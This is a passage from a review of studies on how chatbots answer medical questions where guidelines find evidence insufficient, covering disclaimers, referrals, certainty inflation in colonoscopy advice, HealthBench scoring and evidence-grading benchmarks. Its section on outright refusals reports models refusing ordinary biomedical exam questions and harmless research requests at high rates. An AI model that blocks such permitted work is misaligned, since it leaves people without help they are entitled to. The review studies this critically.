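The kind of treatment may explain some of the difference. All five open treatments in the shoulder study are alternative medicine or close to it, and many medical writers are sceptical of them. A model that repeats prevailing medical opinion, as ChatGPT seemed to do on herniated discs, would reject these treatments and endorse everyday ones such as anti-inflammatory drugs.

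Some of Wang and Chen's examples fit this explanation. Where evidence was insufficient, GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" about drugs for anxiety in people with chronic lung disease and about removing carpets to relieve asthma, and "no" about lycopene, a tomato pigment sold as a supplement, for preventing prostate cancer. But it answered "yes" about dry needling for neck pain, where the source found no added benefit. No study has tested the explanation by comparing familiar and unfamiliar treatments with equally weak evidence.

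Guidelines from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and Department of Defense often state that evidence is insufficient, as do some in urology, dermatology, physiotherapy, and ear, nose and throat medicine. No comparison of a model with any of these guidelines seems to report results for such statements separately, so it would be worth testing how models handle them.

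## Refusals, referrals and firm wording

An answer can match a guideline's content and still misrepresent how settled the matter is. "You should have this test" and "this test is an option" might both be coded as agreeing with the guideline, but a patient would act on them differently. A smaller group of studies has coded the form of answers, such as whether the model refused, sent the user to a doctor, or gave advice more firmly than the guideline.

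Coders often merge four kinds of statement that they should code separately. A refusal is a statement that the model will not answer the question. A referral is advice to see a clinician. A disclaimer is about the model ("I am an AI and can't give medical advice"). A statement that evidence is lacking is about the research, and only this kind conveys what a guideline panel means by "insufficient evidence". One answer may contain several of these.

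Doubt about the model is easy to confuse with doubt about the research. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, a commentary on software that helps panels write guidelines, recommends reporting the two separately. It argues that software should hold back when its own confidence is low, and that weak evidence alone is not enough reason to do so. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that has information about the Task Force's I statement on vitamin D screening can say with confidence that the evidence is insufficient, so there is no reason for it to refuse.

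### ChatGPT in February 2023

In *A vignette-based evaluation of ChatGPT's ability*, Nastasi, Courtright and colleagues (2023) put 96 questions to the original ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). They wrote the questions as patients might, about three situations: whether to have blood lipids such as cholesterol checked, whether to go to the emergency room with chest pain, and whether to continue aggressive treatment for severe heart failure or choose palliative care. For each situation, they varied the medical details and the patient's age, race, gender and insurance.

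Two physicians coded the type of recommendation as "none" if ChatGPT gave only background information, advice to talk to a clinician, or both. They coded it as general if ChatGPT proposed a course of action for a broad group of patients, and as specific if it told the individual patient what to do.

| Situation | None | General | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipid screening | 2 | 18 | 12 |
| Chest pain | 0 | 0 | 32 |
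| Heart failure | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 34 (35%) | 18 (19%) | 44 (46%) |

Nearly all of the 35% comes from the heart failure questions, where ChatGPT described palliative care and advised a discussion with a clinician every time, so the figure is not a refusal rate. That reply is sensible because the choice depends so much on what the patient values. The overall split mostly reflects which three situations the researchers picked, and a fourth could have changed it a lot. Only five of the 96 answers, all on heart failure, opened with a disclaimer about being an AI.

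Nastasi and colleagues also report that 93 answers (97%) acknowledged uncertainty, including all 32 lipid answers. An answer met this criterion if it listed several possible diagnoses, stated the limits of an assessment by text, or asked for more information. The physicians also gave credit when a recommendation depended on further clinical or personal factors. ChatGPT never asked a follow-up question, so its answers must have passed in other ways.

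The 97% measures how often ChatGPT allowed for not knowing enough about the patient, not how often it addressed the state of the evidence. An answer like "It depends on your age and family history" would pass even if the service had an I statement and the answer never mentioned that the evidence was insufficient.

The physicians used guidelines such as those of the American Heart Association (AHA) and the USPSTF, and judged 31 of the 32 answers on lipid screening appropriate. In the other answer, ChatGPT recommended regular lipid screening for every adult as a firm rule. The 18 general answers described what a typical patient in an age group might do under the AHA guideline. Nastasi and colleagues criticize ChatGPT for citing this guideline and ignoring others that differ from it. An answer could therefore be judged appropriate without telling the user that expert bodies disagreed.

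They also noticed that changing one social detail sometimes turned a confident recommendation into a disclaimer. They asked each question only once, so chance could explain some of these changes.

### Disclaimers and referrals since 2023

The clearest evidence of a trend comes from Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou's *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025). They collected 500 medical questions that people often search for online and asked a range of models each question three times between February and April 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the model explicitly said that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so "consult your physician" did not count.

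| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The decline is real, but these averages make it look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had a rate of 57.2%, which seems to account for most of the 2024 average. Rates also varied widely by topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers on mental health and 0.3% of those on medication safety.

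Models had largely dropped disclaimers such as "I'm not a doctor", but they still told people to see one. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave 227 real patients' questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised the user to consult a professional, at least if symptoms persisted. xAI's Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the test by Sharma and colleagues, but 89% of its answers in this study contained a plain or urgent referral.

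The 97% probably overstates how often models refer people who ask about routine prevention. Reis and colleagues kept only questions from people with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen anyone about them, and a referral is often right for such people. All four models also gave stronger referrals when the case was more urgent.

They coded disclaimers and referrals on one five-point scale, from no disclaimer to an urgent referral, and recorded only the highest point each answer reached, so a disclaimer went unrecorded if the same answer also gave a referral. GPT-4o coded the full set. On a sample, its agreement with two doctors was moderate to substantial, with weighted kappas between 0.415 and 0.707. The doctors' agreement with each other ranged from 0.583 to 0.756.

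Reis and colleagues suggest that differing definitions help explain why published disclaimer rates conflict, and other studies support this. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, on the childhood illness Kawasaki disease, counts disclaimers and reminders to see a professional together. GPT-4o's combined rate was 1.3% with one prompt and around 70% with another. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues had found them in 1.7% of the answers that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave about mammograms, and in none of the November version's answers.

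In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of low back pain, two newer models, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, added a disclaimer to every answer to a text question and to none of their answers about images. Sharma and colleagues used different questions and probably a different definition of a disclaimer, so this result doesn't show that disclaimers have become common again. No one seems to have repeated their test on models from 2026.

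### Outright refusals

Language models now very rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026), a test in nine languages, counts an answer as a refusal only if the model explicitly declines and gives no useful information. None of the four models it checked refused any of the 400 questions in English. Across all nine languages, GPT-4o refused 0.44% of questions, mostly in Swahili and Zulu, and the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% (two of 3,600).

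In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, on eight sets of biomedical questions. The model refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions on at least five of the sets. By contrast, two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions on the three general text sets.

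These were exam and diagnosis questions, not requests for advice, and the refusals varied by topic. On MedQA, a set modelled on US medical licensing exams, 92.3% of the refused questions came from the basic science part of the exam. On a set about rare diseases, Fable 5 refused almost all cases, especially those of inherited metabolic disease. Removing the clinical role from the prompt turned only 9.3% of the refusals into answers.

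A safety filter is one possible cause of the refusals. On one set, 87.2% of them came back as empty text with a refusal flag, as they would if something had blocked the answer before the model wrote it. Anthropic describes a filter for dangerous biology and chemistry, but most of the refused material was standard teaching content. Okonkwo and colleagues could not establish whether the filter was responsible.

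One of the eight sets, PubMedQA, comes closer to the question of missing evidence. It gives the model a study's abstract and asks for "yes", "no" or "maybe". Fable 5 refused 200 of its 1,000 questions. Okonkwo and colleagues analysed refusals by subject matter. They did not compare refusals on the "maybe" questions with refusals on the rest, which would have shown whether unclear findings made refusal more likely.

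*RefusalBench* (2026) found high refusal rates in biology too. Three models, including GPT-5.5 at 57.9%, refused more than half of a set of research requests designed to be harmless. The requests came from simulated researchers, so the figure doesn't indicate how often GPT-5.5 would refuse a patient.

No study seems to report a refusal rate for questions on which a guideline body has declared the evidence insufficient. *HealMed* does not separate questions by strength of evidence, and the USPSTF test counted refusals, like most other answers, as equivocation. The low overall refusal rates suggest that outright refusal of such questions is uncommon in most current models.

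### Certainty inflation in colonoscopy advice

Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed test of wording in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*. They use "certainty inflation" to mean presenting a weak or poorly supported recommendation in firm language. They took all 59 statements from four colorectal guidelines of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, which cover removing growths from the bowel, follow-up after removal and after cancer, and inherited risk.

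The researchers wrote a short clinical case for each statement. In December 2025 they gave the cases to GPT-5.2 through the ordinary ChatGPT website, asking "what is the most appropriate management approach in this situation?" according to current guidelines.

Three specialists judged whether each answer was adherent and whether it was calibrated, and the majority decided. An answer was adherent if its content agreed with the guideline. It was calibrated if the firmness of its wording suited both the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. For instance, an answer that used "should" or "must" for a weak recommendation was not calibrated.

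| Statements | Adherent | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Strong recommendation (44) | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| Weak recommendation (15) | 93.3% | 33.3% |
| High- or moderate-quality evidence (41) | 92.7% | 90.2% |
| Low-quality evidence (18) | 88.9% | 44.4% |
| All (59) | 91.5% | 74.6% |

GPT-5.2 got the content right as often for weak recommendations as for strong ones, but the specialists faulted its wording on two thirds of the weak ones. A study that measured only concordance would have missed the problem in most of these answers.

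The published counts contain small errors. The reported total of calibrated answers is 44, but the counts for strong and weak recommendations add up to 43, and those for better and poorer evidence add up to 45. If each breakdown contains a single miscount, the true rate for weak recommendations is either 33% or 40%, which changes little.

Under the same assumption, GPT-5.2 suitably worded at most one of the eight weak recommendations based on low-quality evidence, compared with five or six of the seven weak recommendations based on better evidence. Certainty inflation was apparently worst for the statements most like an insufficient-evidence statement, although eight is a very small sample.

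Maida and colleagues then repeated all the questions with a longer prompt that told the model to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, and to calibrate its wording to them. Calibration rose from 44 answers (74.6%) to 56 (94.9%). Adherence rose from 54 answers to 57, which could be due to chance.

Strong recommendations made up 44 of the 59 statements, and only three of GPT-5.2's answers were still miscalibrated, so it must have kept most of the strong advice firm rather than hedging everything. This assumes that the specialists penalised timid wording as well as bold wording, as their definition implies. The model could evidently gauge how firm each recommendation was to some extent, but didn't convey it until asked. Similarly, models in the USPSTF test were better at naming the panel's grade than at giving advice that matched it.

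The improvement may not carry over to ordinary use. The original question asked for the single most appropriate approach, which invites a definite reply, whereas the new prompt named the two things the specialists would check. A doctor who knows these distinctions could copy the prompt, but few patients would think of it. Instructions also don't always work so well. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tests whether models preserve the uncertainty in clinical text, and reports that explicitly instructing them to do so did not fully prevent distortion.

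The specialists knew the strength and evidence rating of every statement when they coded the answers. Maida and colleagues say this was necessary because calibration means comparing the wording with the guideline. But a rater who knows that a recommendation is weak will watch for the word "should". The raters' almost perfect agreement on calibration (kappa 0.912) doesn't rule out this bias, since all three knew the ratings. One of them had also helped write the cases. The raters could instead have judged how firm each answer sounded before seeing the guideline's rating.

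The study tested only one model. It ran each question once per prompt, so a second run might have given somewhat different rates. The figure for weak recommendations is based on 15 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 58%.

These results concern a related but different problem, because all 59 statements gave advice, even if some of it was weak. A prompt that softens a model's wording would fix the error that Maida and colleagues measured, but the model might still recommend things that no panel has recommended.

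### What HealthBench rewards

OpenAI's HealthBench is a widely used test that scores full answers, not multiple-choice picks. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own marking criteria written by physicians. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe how the scoring works. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or misleading content, and the score for an answer is

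score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available

with anything below zero raised to zero.

"Responding under uncertainty" is one of the test's seven themes. Models score higher on it if they express uncertainty when the clinical situation is ambiguous or the medical evidence is weak. Asking for more information about the patient can resolve an ambiguous situation, but it can't make up for a lack of trials.

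In Ravichandran and colleagues' example of this theme, a user demanded a final answer on the cause of a headache but refused to give more details. The model replied that it had too little information to make a diagnosis, listed some possible causes and advised seeing a professional. It earned a perfect score, with five points for hedging and five for answering the query and recommending professional advice.

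Those two criteria are reasonable for marking an answer about an unexplained headache, but under them "it depends, so ask your doctor" would get full marks as an answer about vitamin D screening, without any mention of the evidence. HealthBench's criteria vary by conversation, so some may well require the model to say that studies are lacking. But a good score on the theme would not prove that a model does this.

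*GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, makes the related criticism that HealthBench does not formally link its criteria to the ranking of medical evidence, so it is unclear whether the "correct" answers match what guidelines support. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, object more broadly to treating human opinion as the truth about treatments. Their objection has some force here, because physicians often use treatments that a panel has declined to endorse, and could write criteria that reward answers recommending those treatments.

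*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) borrows from HealthBench's uncertainty theme but marks down generic hedging. On its five-point scale, "please consult a doctor" with no mention of the specific uncertainty scores 2, naming the source of the uncertainty scores 3, and matching the answer's confidence to the available evidence scores 4. This would distinguish equivocating from reporting the evidence gap much better than most of the codes used so far. But its example of a source of uncertainty is a missing chest X-ray, which is again missing information about the patient.

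HealthBench also lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so an answer that overstates the evidence can recover the lost points by being complete and clearly written. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese benchmark, calls this kind of scoring "compensatory" and contrasts it with its own method, which requires an answer to meet a threshold.

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) has the most recent scores for leading models and compares two of them with a smaller medical model. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Professional is a separate benchmark. The adjusted scores correct for answer length.

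| Model | Hard | Hard, adjusted | Professional | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 67.9 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |

The adjustment is large enough to put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench Professional. Length could also affect scores for expressing uncertainty, since a long answer can include both a firm recommendation and a caveat, and could earn points for each.

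GPT-5 had scored 46 on the Hard subset, according to Ravichandran and colleagues, but this doesn't mean that newer models are worse, because the later models ran without extended reasoning and the markers may have differed. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) used the same three LLM raters for old and new models, on the mental health conversations only. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.176, GPT-4.1 scored 0.512 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.624, so overall quality has clearly improved.

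These are all overall scores, and none of the three sources gives recent models' results for the uncertainty theme. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI lists "explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence" among its aims and reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, has improved at explaining uncertainty. It also says that physicians rated the model's answers above those written by other physicians, across 3,500 reviewed responses. OpenAI ran these evaluations itself, and the announcement's text gives no separate score for uncertainty or for questions where the evidence is insufficient.

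## Tests that ask models to rate the evidence

A chatbot that recommends an unproven treatment may lack the information that the evidence is limited, or it may have that information and leave it out. A developer has to supply missing information, perhaps by letting the model search, but a better prompt might be enough if the model merely leaves it out. An ordinary answer doesn't show which problem occurred, so some researchers have asked models directly how good the evidence is, or made them choose from a list of answers that includes "insufficient".

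In one test, the best models correctly named the official letter grade for 94.4% of the US Preventive Services Task Force's recommendations. But the Task Force publishes those grades and many websites repeat them, so a model can reproduce them without being able to judge evidence. Models have done much worse on tests that require judgement or cover less well-known findings.

### A grade read from inside the model

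A language model turns the words it processes into lists of numbers called activations, which sometimes contain information that never appears in the model's answer. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (June 2026), Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh tested whether activations reveal how strong the evidence for a medical claim is, and whether the model can state that strength when asked.

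For the test, Tayebi Arasteh collected 20,611 claims with known grades from four sources and converted the grades to a common scale. The table shows the conversion for three of the sources: the USPSTF, a separate US panel that reviews community health programmes, and a database of randomised trials.

| Common level | USPSTF | Community health panel | Trial database |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | Strong finding for or against | None |
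| Moderate | B | Other findings for or against | Best-scoring quarter |
| Low | C | Insufficient evidence | Middle half |
| Very low | D and I | None | Worst-scoring quarter |

The fourth source lists 395 medical practices that later trials overturned. All are labeled "high" because the label reflects how good the evidence seemed before the reversal.

Tayebi Arasteh then ran the claims through 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, and recorded the activations at the end of each claim. A linear classifier, which computes a separate weighted sum of the activations for each evidence level, was trained on 14,425 claims to predict their levels. Another 3,093 claims were used to choose the best layer of each model to read from, and a final 3,093 to test the classifier. Separately, Tayebi Arasteh asked each model to rate the evidence for the test claims as high, moderate,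 low or very low.

The main measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For a single level, such as "very low", it has a simple meaning:

AUROC = the probability that a random claim at that level gets a higher score for that level than a random claim from the other levels

The study averages the AUROC over the four levels. On a scale from 0 to 100, random scores give an AUROC of 50 and perfect sorting gives 100. Ties count as half.

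The classifier's median AUROC across the 22 models was 71.8, so it put such a pair in the right order about 72% of the time. The models' own ratings were no better than random guessing, which would be right for 25% of claims. The median model stated the right level for 22.2% of claims, or 21.8% when the prompt included eight worked examples. Without examples, six of the 22 models gave almost the same rating every time or didn't follow the format, so Tayebi Arasteh left them out of that comparison.

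Tayebi Arasteh concludes that these models carry a signal about evidence strength that they do not express, but the study's own checks suggest a much weaker reading. The conclusion would be important if it held, because it would mean that the models' problem is mainly one of expression.

### What the classifier learned

A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim reached an AUROC of 78.9, higher than the activations of any of the 22 models achieved. Adding the activations to the word counts made the result worse. The paper describes the signal as "largely lexical", meaning that it comes mostly from the vocabulary of the claims.

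Vocabulary could reveal a claim's grade because each source has its own style. The typical USPSTF claim is nine words long, while the typical description of an overturned practice is 130 words long, and the example printed in the paper contains the word "reversal". Overturned practices make up 395 of the 513 claims at the high level, so a program could find most of those claims by looking for long texts.

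The signal also failed to transfer between grading systems. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the classifier on two systems and tested it on the third, its AUROC fell to 52.0, about chance. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), gave the best results. If the classifier had been detecting medical knowledge, the models with 70 billion parameters should have done better.

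The classifier was also less accurate than a constant answer would have been. It assigned the right level to a median of 47.0% of claims, but always answering "low" would have scored 48.5%, because almost half of the test claims were at that level. When used to warn of weakly supported claims, as proposed, it was correct about 70.6% of the time, while flagging every claim would have been correct 72.9% of the time. The AUROC is better evidence that the activations contain relevant information, since a constant answer would score only 50.

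The models' poor ratings are also hard to interpret because the models could hardly have known how the correct levels were assigned. About 96% of the graded claims came from the trial database, where a claim's level depended on how an automated risk-of-bias score ranked its trial against the others in the collection. For example, the claim "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces" has the level "very low", which nobody could work out from the sentence because it doesn't describe the trial. The classifier could learn how levels were assigned from thousands of labelled examples, while the models were given eight at most.

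A model might have lost marks for applying ordinary standards. Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts as high quality, and a panel lowers the rating for specific flaws. A model following that rule would often answer "moderate" or "high" about a trial result that the answer key rated "low". The results only partly fit this explanation. Without examples, the models trailed the classifier by about 40 points on each of the two weakest levels and beat it by 14 points on the moderate level, as would happen if they tended to answer "moderate". But they trailed it most on the high level, by about 51 points, though that level had only 77 test claims.

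### One level for "doesn't work" and "nobody knows"

For insufficient-evidence statements, the most serious problem is that the bottom row of the conversion table, the very low level, combines 19 claims graded D with 49 graded I. A model that distinguished the two grades perfectly would score no better than one that mixed them up, so the study can't show whether models confuse a service that doesn't work with one that nobody has properly tested.

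The merger also misrepresents the D grade, which the Task Force gives only when it is fairly sure of its verdict. Screening for genital herpes has a D, so Tayebi Arasteh's scale rates the evidence as very weak. Similarly, the scale converts a C to "low". The conversion treats the letters as a measure of evidence alone, although they also reflect the size of the benefit.

An insufficient-evidence finding from the community health panel goes into the low level, one step above an I statement from the USPSTF. To get full marks, a classifier that had learned a single concept of "insufficient evidence" would have had to split it between two levels, which may partly explain why the signal didn't transfer.

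Tayebi Arasteh did record the distinction in a separate truth label, which marks D claims as false and I claims as uncertain. But the analyses of truth leave out the I claims and compare only true claims with false ones. Someone could reuse the dataset to test whether models distinguish the two grades, although 68 claims is a small number for training a classifier.

The study included no leading closed model because it needed access to activations, which only open-weight models allow. Closed models can still state a grade when asked, and the USPSTF letter task suggests that the best ones would do better than chance on a familiar scale. I think the study shows that a simple classifier can partly predict its labels from a claim's wording, but leaves open whether models can identify thin evidence.

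### Matching the conclusions of systematic reviews

A systematic review collects all the studies on a question and weighs them together, so its conclusions make a more natural answer key. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, 2025) took 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews and gave 24 models the studies the reviewers had used. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another.

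The models had five answers to choose from, and two of them concern a lack of evidence.

| Answer | When it is correct |
|---|---|
| Higher | The reviewers reported an increase, even if they wrote "may increase" |
| Lower | The reviewers reported a decrease, even if they wrote "may reduce" |
| No difference | They reported no difference, or no significant difference |
| Uncertain effect | They analysed the data but were too uncertain to judge the effect |
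| Insufficient data | No study had enough data on that comparison and outcome |

Few tests separate insufficient data from an uncertain effect, and the USPSTF would use the letter I for either. A model has to detect that something is missing from the studies to identify insufficient data, whereas identifying an uncertain effect requires it to classify a reported result as untrustworthy.

DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of answers correct, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. The models were most accurate when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower", and somewhat less accurate when it was "no difference" or "insufficient data". All of them did poorly on "uncertain effect". Polzak and colleagues show these results by answer only in charts, but they report that the models consistently avoided "uncertain effect" and often confused it with "no difference".

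This test helps separate what models know from how they phrase it, because "uncertain effect" was a listed answer and as easy to write as "higher". A conversational style therefore can't explain the models' errors. GPT-4.1 had done well at naming the USPSTF's letter grades, so remembering a panel's verdict and reaching one from the studies are evidently different skills.

Some errors were only in formatting. Eight of the 24 models gave a valid answer to fewer than 60% of the questions, and DeepSeek V3 lost a mark on a question about newborn deaths apparently because it put asterisks around the correct word. But even among valid answers, an average of only 58.1% were correct.

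### One question that every model got wrong

During the COVID-19 pandemic, schools often sent pupils home for ten days after contact with a case. One alternative was to let them attend as long as they tested negative every day. One question in the benchmark is whether the rate of any PCR-confirmed infection is higher, lower or the same with daily testing compared with isolation. The review relied on a single trial in schools, and the models received its full text.

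DeepSeek V3 looked up the trial's result for symptomatic infections. The rate with daily testing was 0.96 times the rate with isolation (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.22). The model noted that the difference was not significant and answered "no difference".

The correct answer was "uncertain effect", and none of the 24 models gave it. The reviewers were uncertain because many PCR results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. Data on staff were available for only 76% of the schools that used isolation and 83% of those that used testing. DeepSeek V3 mentioned neither problem, although the interval it quoted ranged from a quarter fewer infections to about a fifth more. Its answer also covered only infections with symptoms, while the question was about all infections.

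"No significant difference" means that a study failed to detect a difference. It supports "no difference" only if the study was good enough to have found one. A model that treats the two phrases as equivalent turns an I statement into something like a D grade, as the constructed "advice against" answer did for vitamin D screening.

The answer key doesn't always make the distinction either. Polzak and colleagues coded a conclusion as "no difference" whenever the reviewers wrote "no significant difference", so two results with equally wide confidence intervals could get different labels depending on the reviewers' wording. In one case, DeepSeek V3 read two conflicting studies about drains after surgery and answered "uncertain effect". The reviewers had pooled the studies and found no significant difference, so the answer counted as wrong. Wang and Chen's benchmark is similarly inconsistent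 about "no" and "no evidence".

Polzak and colleagues also discarded conclusions in which the reviewers reported a difference but said they were very uncertain about it. This made the answer key less ambiguous, but it removed many of the cases that patients would most need explained.

Another question was about whether the choice between two ways of monitoring premature babies' feeding affects their risk of a serious bowel disease. The only study had 87 babies, with two cases of the disease in one group and none in the other. Only DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", explaining that these numbers were too small to support a conclusion.

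In a second version of the test, the prompt told models to act as a Cochrane reviewer, summarise each study and grade it against a table of evidence levels before answering. They were still less accurate when the evidence was weaker, and DeepSeek V3's overall accuracy fell by nearly 20%. The summarising step may have lost details that the models needed. A prompt about strength and quality had greatly improved GPT-5.2's wording in colonoscopy advice, but that task only required the model to convey ratings that a guideline had already published, not to produce them.

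### Whether supplying the studies helps

Polzak and colleagues gave their models the studies every time, so they couldn't directly test whether access to the research improves answers. They did compare full articles with abstracts. The best models usually did better with the full text, by 4.8 percentage points for DeepSeek R1, while most of the weakest did better with abstracts alone, probably because they handled long inputs poorly.

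Wang and Chen compared answers with and without sources on questions from Cochrane reviews, and their results suggest that a lack of information wasn't the only problem. Without sources, GPT-5 was right on 65% of the questions whose answer was "no", but it recognised only 37% of the evidence gaps. When it did answer "no evidence", it was wrong seven times out of ten. So GPT-5 was bad at identifying gaps as well as reluctant to report them.

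Missing knowledge is part of the explanation. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 59.1% on the least-cited reviews to 79.1% on the most-cited ones, as expected if it had learned more about famous research. When Wang and Chen asked it to choose among five labels for the quality of the evidence, GPT-5 was right only 38.8% of the time. One label was "missing", presumably for abstracts that gave no rating, and a model that sees only the question cannot tell whether the abstract gave one.

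Giving GPT-4o-mini the review's own abstract raised its accuracy from 60.3% to 91.6%. That abstract states the conclusion, so this tested reading comprehension. Accuracy rose less with PubMed abstracts, which excluded the review itself.

GPT-5's results with sources should be read with more caution. Wang and Chen reran only 500 questions that it had got wrong. GPT-5 corrected 79% of them when given the review's abstract and 23% when given the PubMed abstracts, but it also corrected 10% when given a random, irrelevant abstract, so some of the improvement came from asking twice. They then estimated overall accuracies of 93.2% with the review's abstract and 75.2% with the PubMed abstracts. These estimates assume that the extra text never turned a right answer into a wrong one, which they didn't check for GPT-5.

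A small study from the GPT-4 era found that giving ChatGPT source text could make its answers worse. Dyckhoff-Shen, Koedel and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT fails challenging the recent ESCMID brain abscess guideline*, asked ChatGPT ten questions about brain abscesses, which are pockets of infection in the brain. They asked each question once on its own and once after giving ChatGPT text from the studies behind a new European guideline. They also asked it to grade the evidence and state the strength of its recommendation.

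Without the studies, ChatGPT called the evidence "moderate to low" on nine of the ten questions, while the guideline's grades ranged from very low to high. On the tenth, about brain imaging, it answered "low", although this was the only recommendation the guideline based on high-grade evidence. ChatGPT had apparently defaulted to a safe-sounding phrase. It did somewhat better on the strength of recommendations, calling its advice "strong" for all four that the guideline rated strong, but also for two that the guideline rated conditional.

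Three specialists who had helped lead work on the guideline scored each answer from 1 (completely correct) to 4 (completely incorrect). By their standard, seven answers were correct without the studies and four with them.

| Question | Guideline | ChatGPT alone | ChatGPT with studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch early from a drip to tablets? | Insufficient evidence, no recommendation | Can be considered in selected patients (2.0) | Seems linked to good outcomes in selected patients, but needs caution and more research (4.0) |
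| Continue with tablets after six weeks or more on a drip? | Conditional advice against, from expert opinion | Can be considered (2.3) | No clear recommendation possible (3.0) |
| Give drugs to prevent seizures? | Conditional advice against, from expert opinion | Controversial (3.0) | No definitive recommendation possible (2.7) |

Neither answer reported the guideline's position on the early switch. The answer with studies described more of their weaknesses but got the worst possible score, while the vaguer answer, "can be considered", was marked correct. ChatGPT also graded the evidence as moderate after reading it. The two specialists who scored this question evidently gave more weight to the favourable comment than to the caveat.

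In the other two rows, ChatGPT made the opposite error. It found nothing on the question in the studies it had received and declined to recommend anything, but the panel had been willing to advise based on expert opinion. This looks like the split that Polzak and colleagues later found. ChatGPT noticed when the studies didn't address the question, but was less sceptical when they contained a weak result. Ten questions are far too few to establish this pattern, and the specialists agreed only moderately on the scores.

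### From rating evidence to giving advice

A model may rank evidence correctly and still give a misleading impression of it. Wang and Chen had GPT-4o-mini rate the evidence behind American Heart Association recommendations from 1 to 5. The average rating was highest, at just over 4, for recommendations based on several trials or pooled analyses, and lowest, at 3.6 to 3.8, for those based on limited data or expert opinion. A patient who heard "3.7 out of 5" would not guess that the recommendation could rest on little more than expert opinion. The association's scale has no class for declining to advise, so the test did not directly measure how the model handles insufficient-evidence statements.

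Benchmark questions built on reviews usually cover a single outcome, but a patient wants to know whether to have the treatment. On vitamin D screening, for example, a model could label all the trial results correctly and would still have to combine them to tell the user that the overall balance of benefits and harms was unknown.

Fact-checking datasets have a related limit. Polzak and colleagues describe two such datasets. MedREQAL has 2,786 questions that test what models recall from Cochrane reviews, and HealthFC has 750 consumer health claims, each with a fact-checking website's analysis. Datasets of this type commonly include a label such as "not enough information". That label can mean that the passage given to the model doesn't settle the claim, which is a much weaker conclusion than a panel's finding that all the published research fails to settle it. A model may choose the label correctly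 just because the passage is off topic.

The prompts in all these tests, like those in the USPSTF letter task, mention evidence or offer "insufficient" as an answer. High scores would therefore show that a model can recognise a gap in the evidence, but not that it would mention one unprompted. Low scores are more worrying, but they don't prove that the model's ordinary advice is misleading, because that advice can include caveats.

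In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of their guideline knowledge models use when they aren't asked for it. They tested ten recent systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, on Chinese-language materials. On 319 multiple-choice questions about guideline recommendations, every system got between 311 and 318 right. They also gave the systems 365 real laboratory reports without stating the clinical problem. On average, the systems earned 77% of the points for picking out the relevant information, but only 16.5% for matching it to evidence.

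Part of that drop comes from the scoring, since a system earned points for matching only if it stated the applicable rule and named a source. Every system scored higher on applying evidence (36.6% on average), so they must sometimes have used a rule without citing it. Zhao and colleagues scored six stages, none of which measures whether a system notices that the evidence is insufficient. During their quality checks, any scoring criterion with too little supporting evidence also went back to the physicians for revision, which may have removed some open questions that would have tested this.

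## How coding rules change the reported result

Researchers who test chatbots on open medical questions define a correct answer so differently that the same answer can pass in one study and fail in another. Suppose a healthy adult asks about a vitamin D test, for which the USPSTF has an I statement, and a chatbot gives one of these two answers, both invented for illustration.

- Answer 1: "Routine testing is not recommended for healthy adults; ask your doctor about your risk."
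- Answer 2: "There isn't enough evidence to recommend for or against routine testing of healthy adults; ask your doctor about your risk."

Both sound cautious and end with the same referral, but only answer 2 reports what the Task Force concluded.

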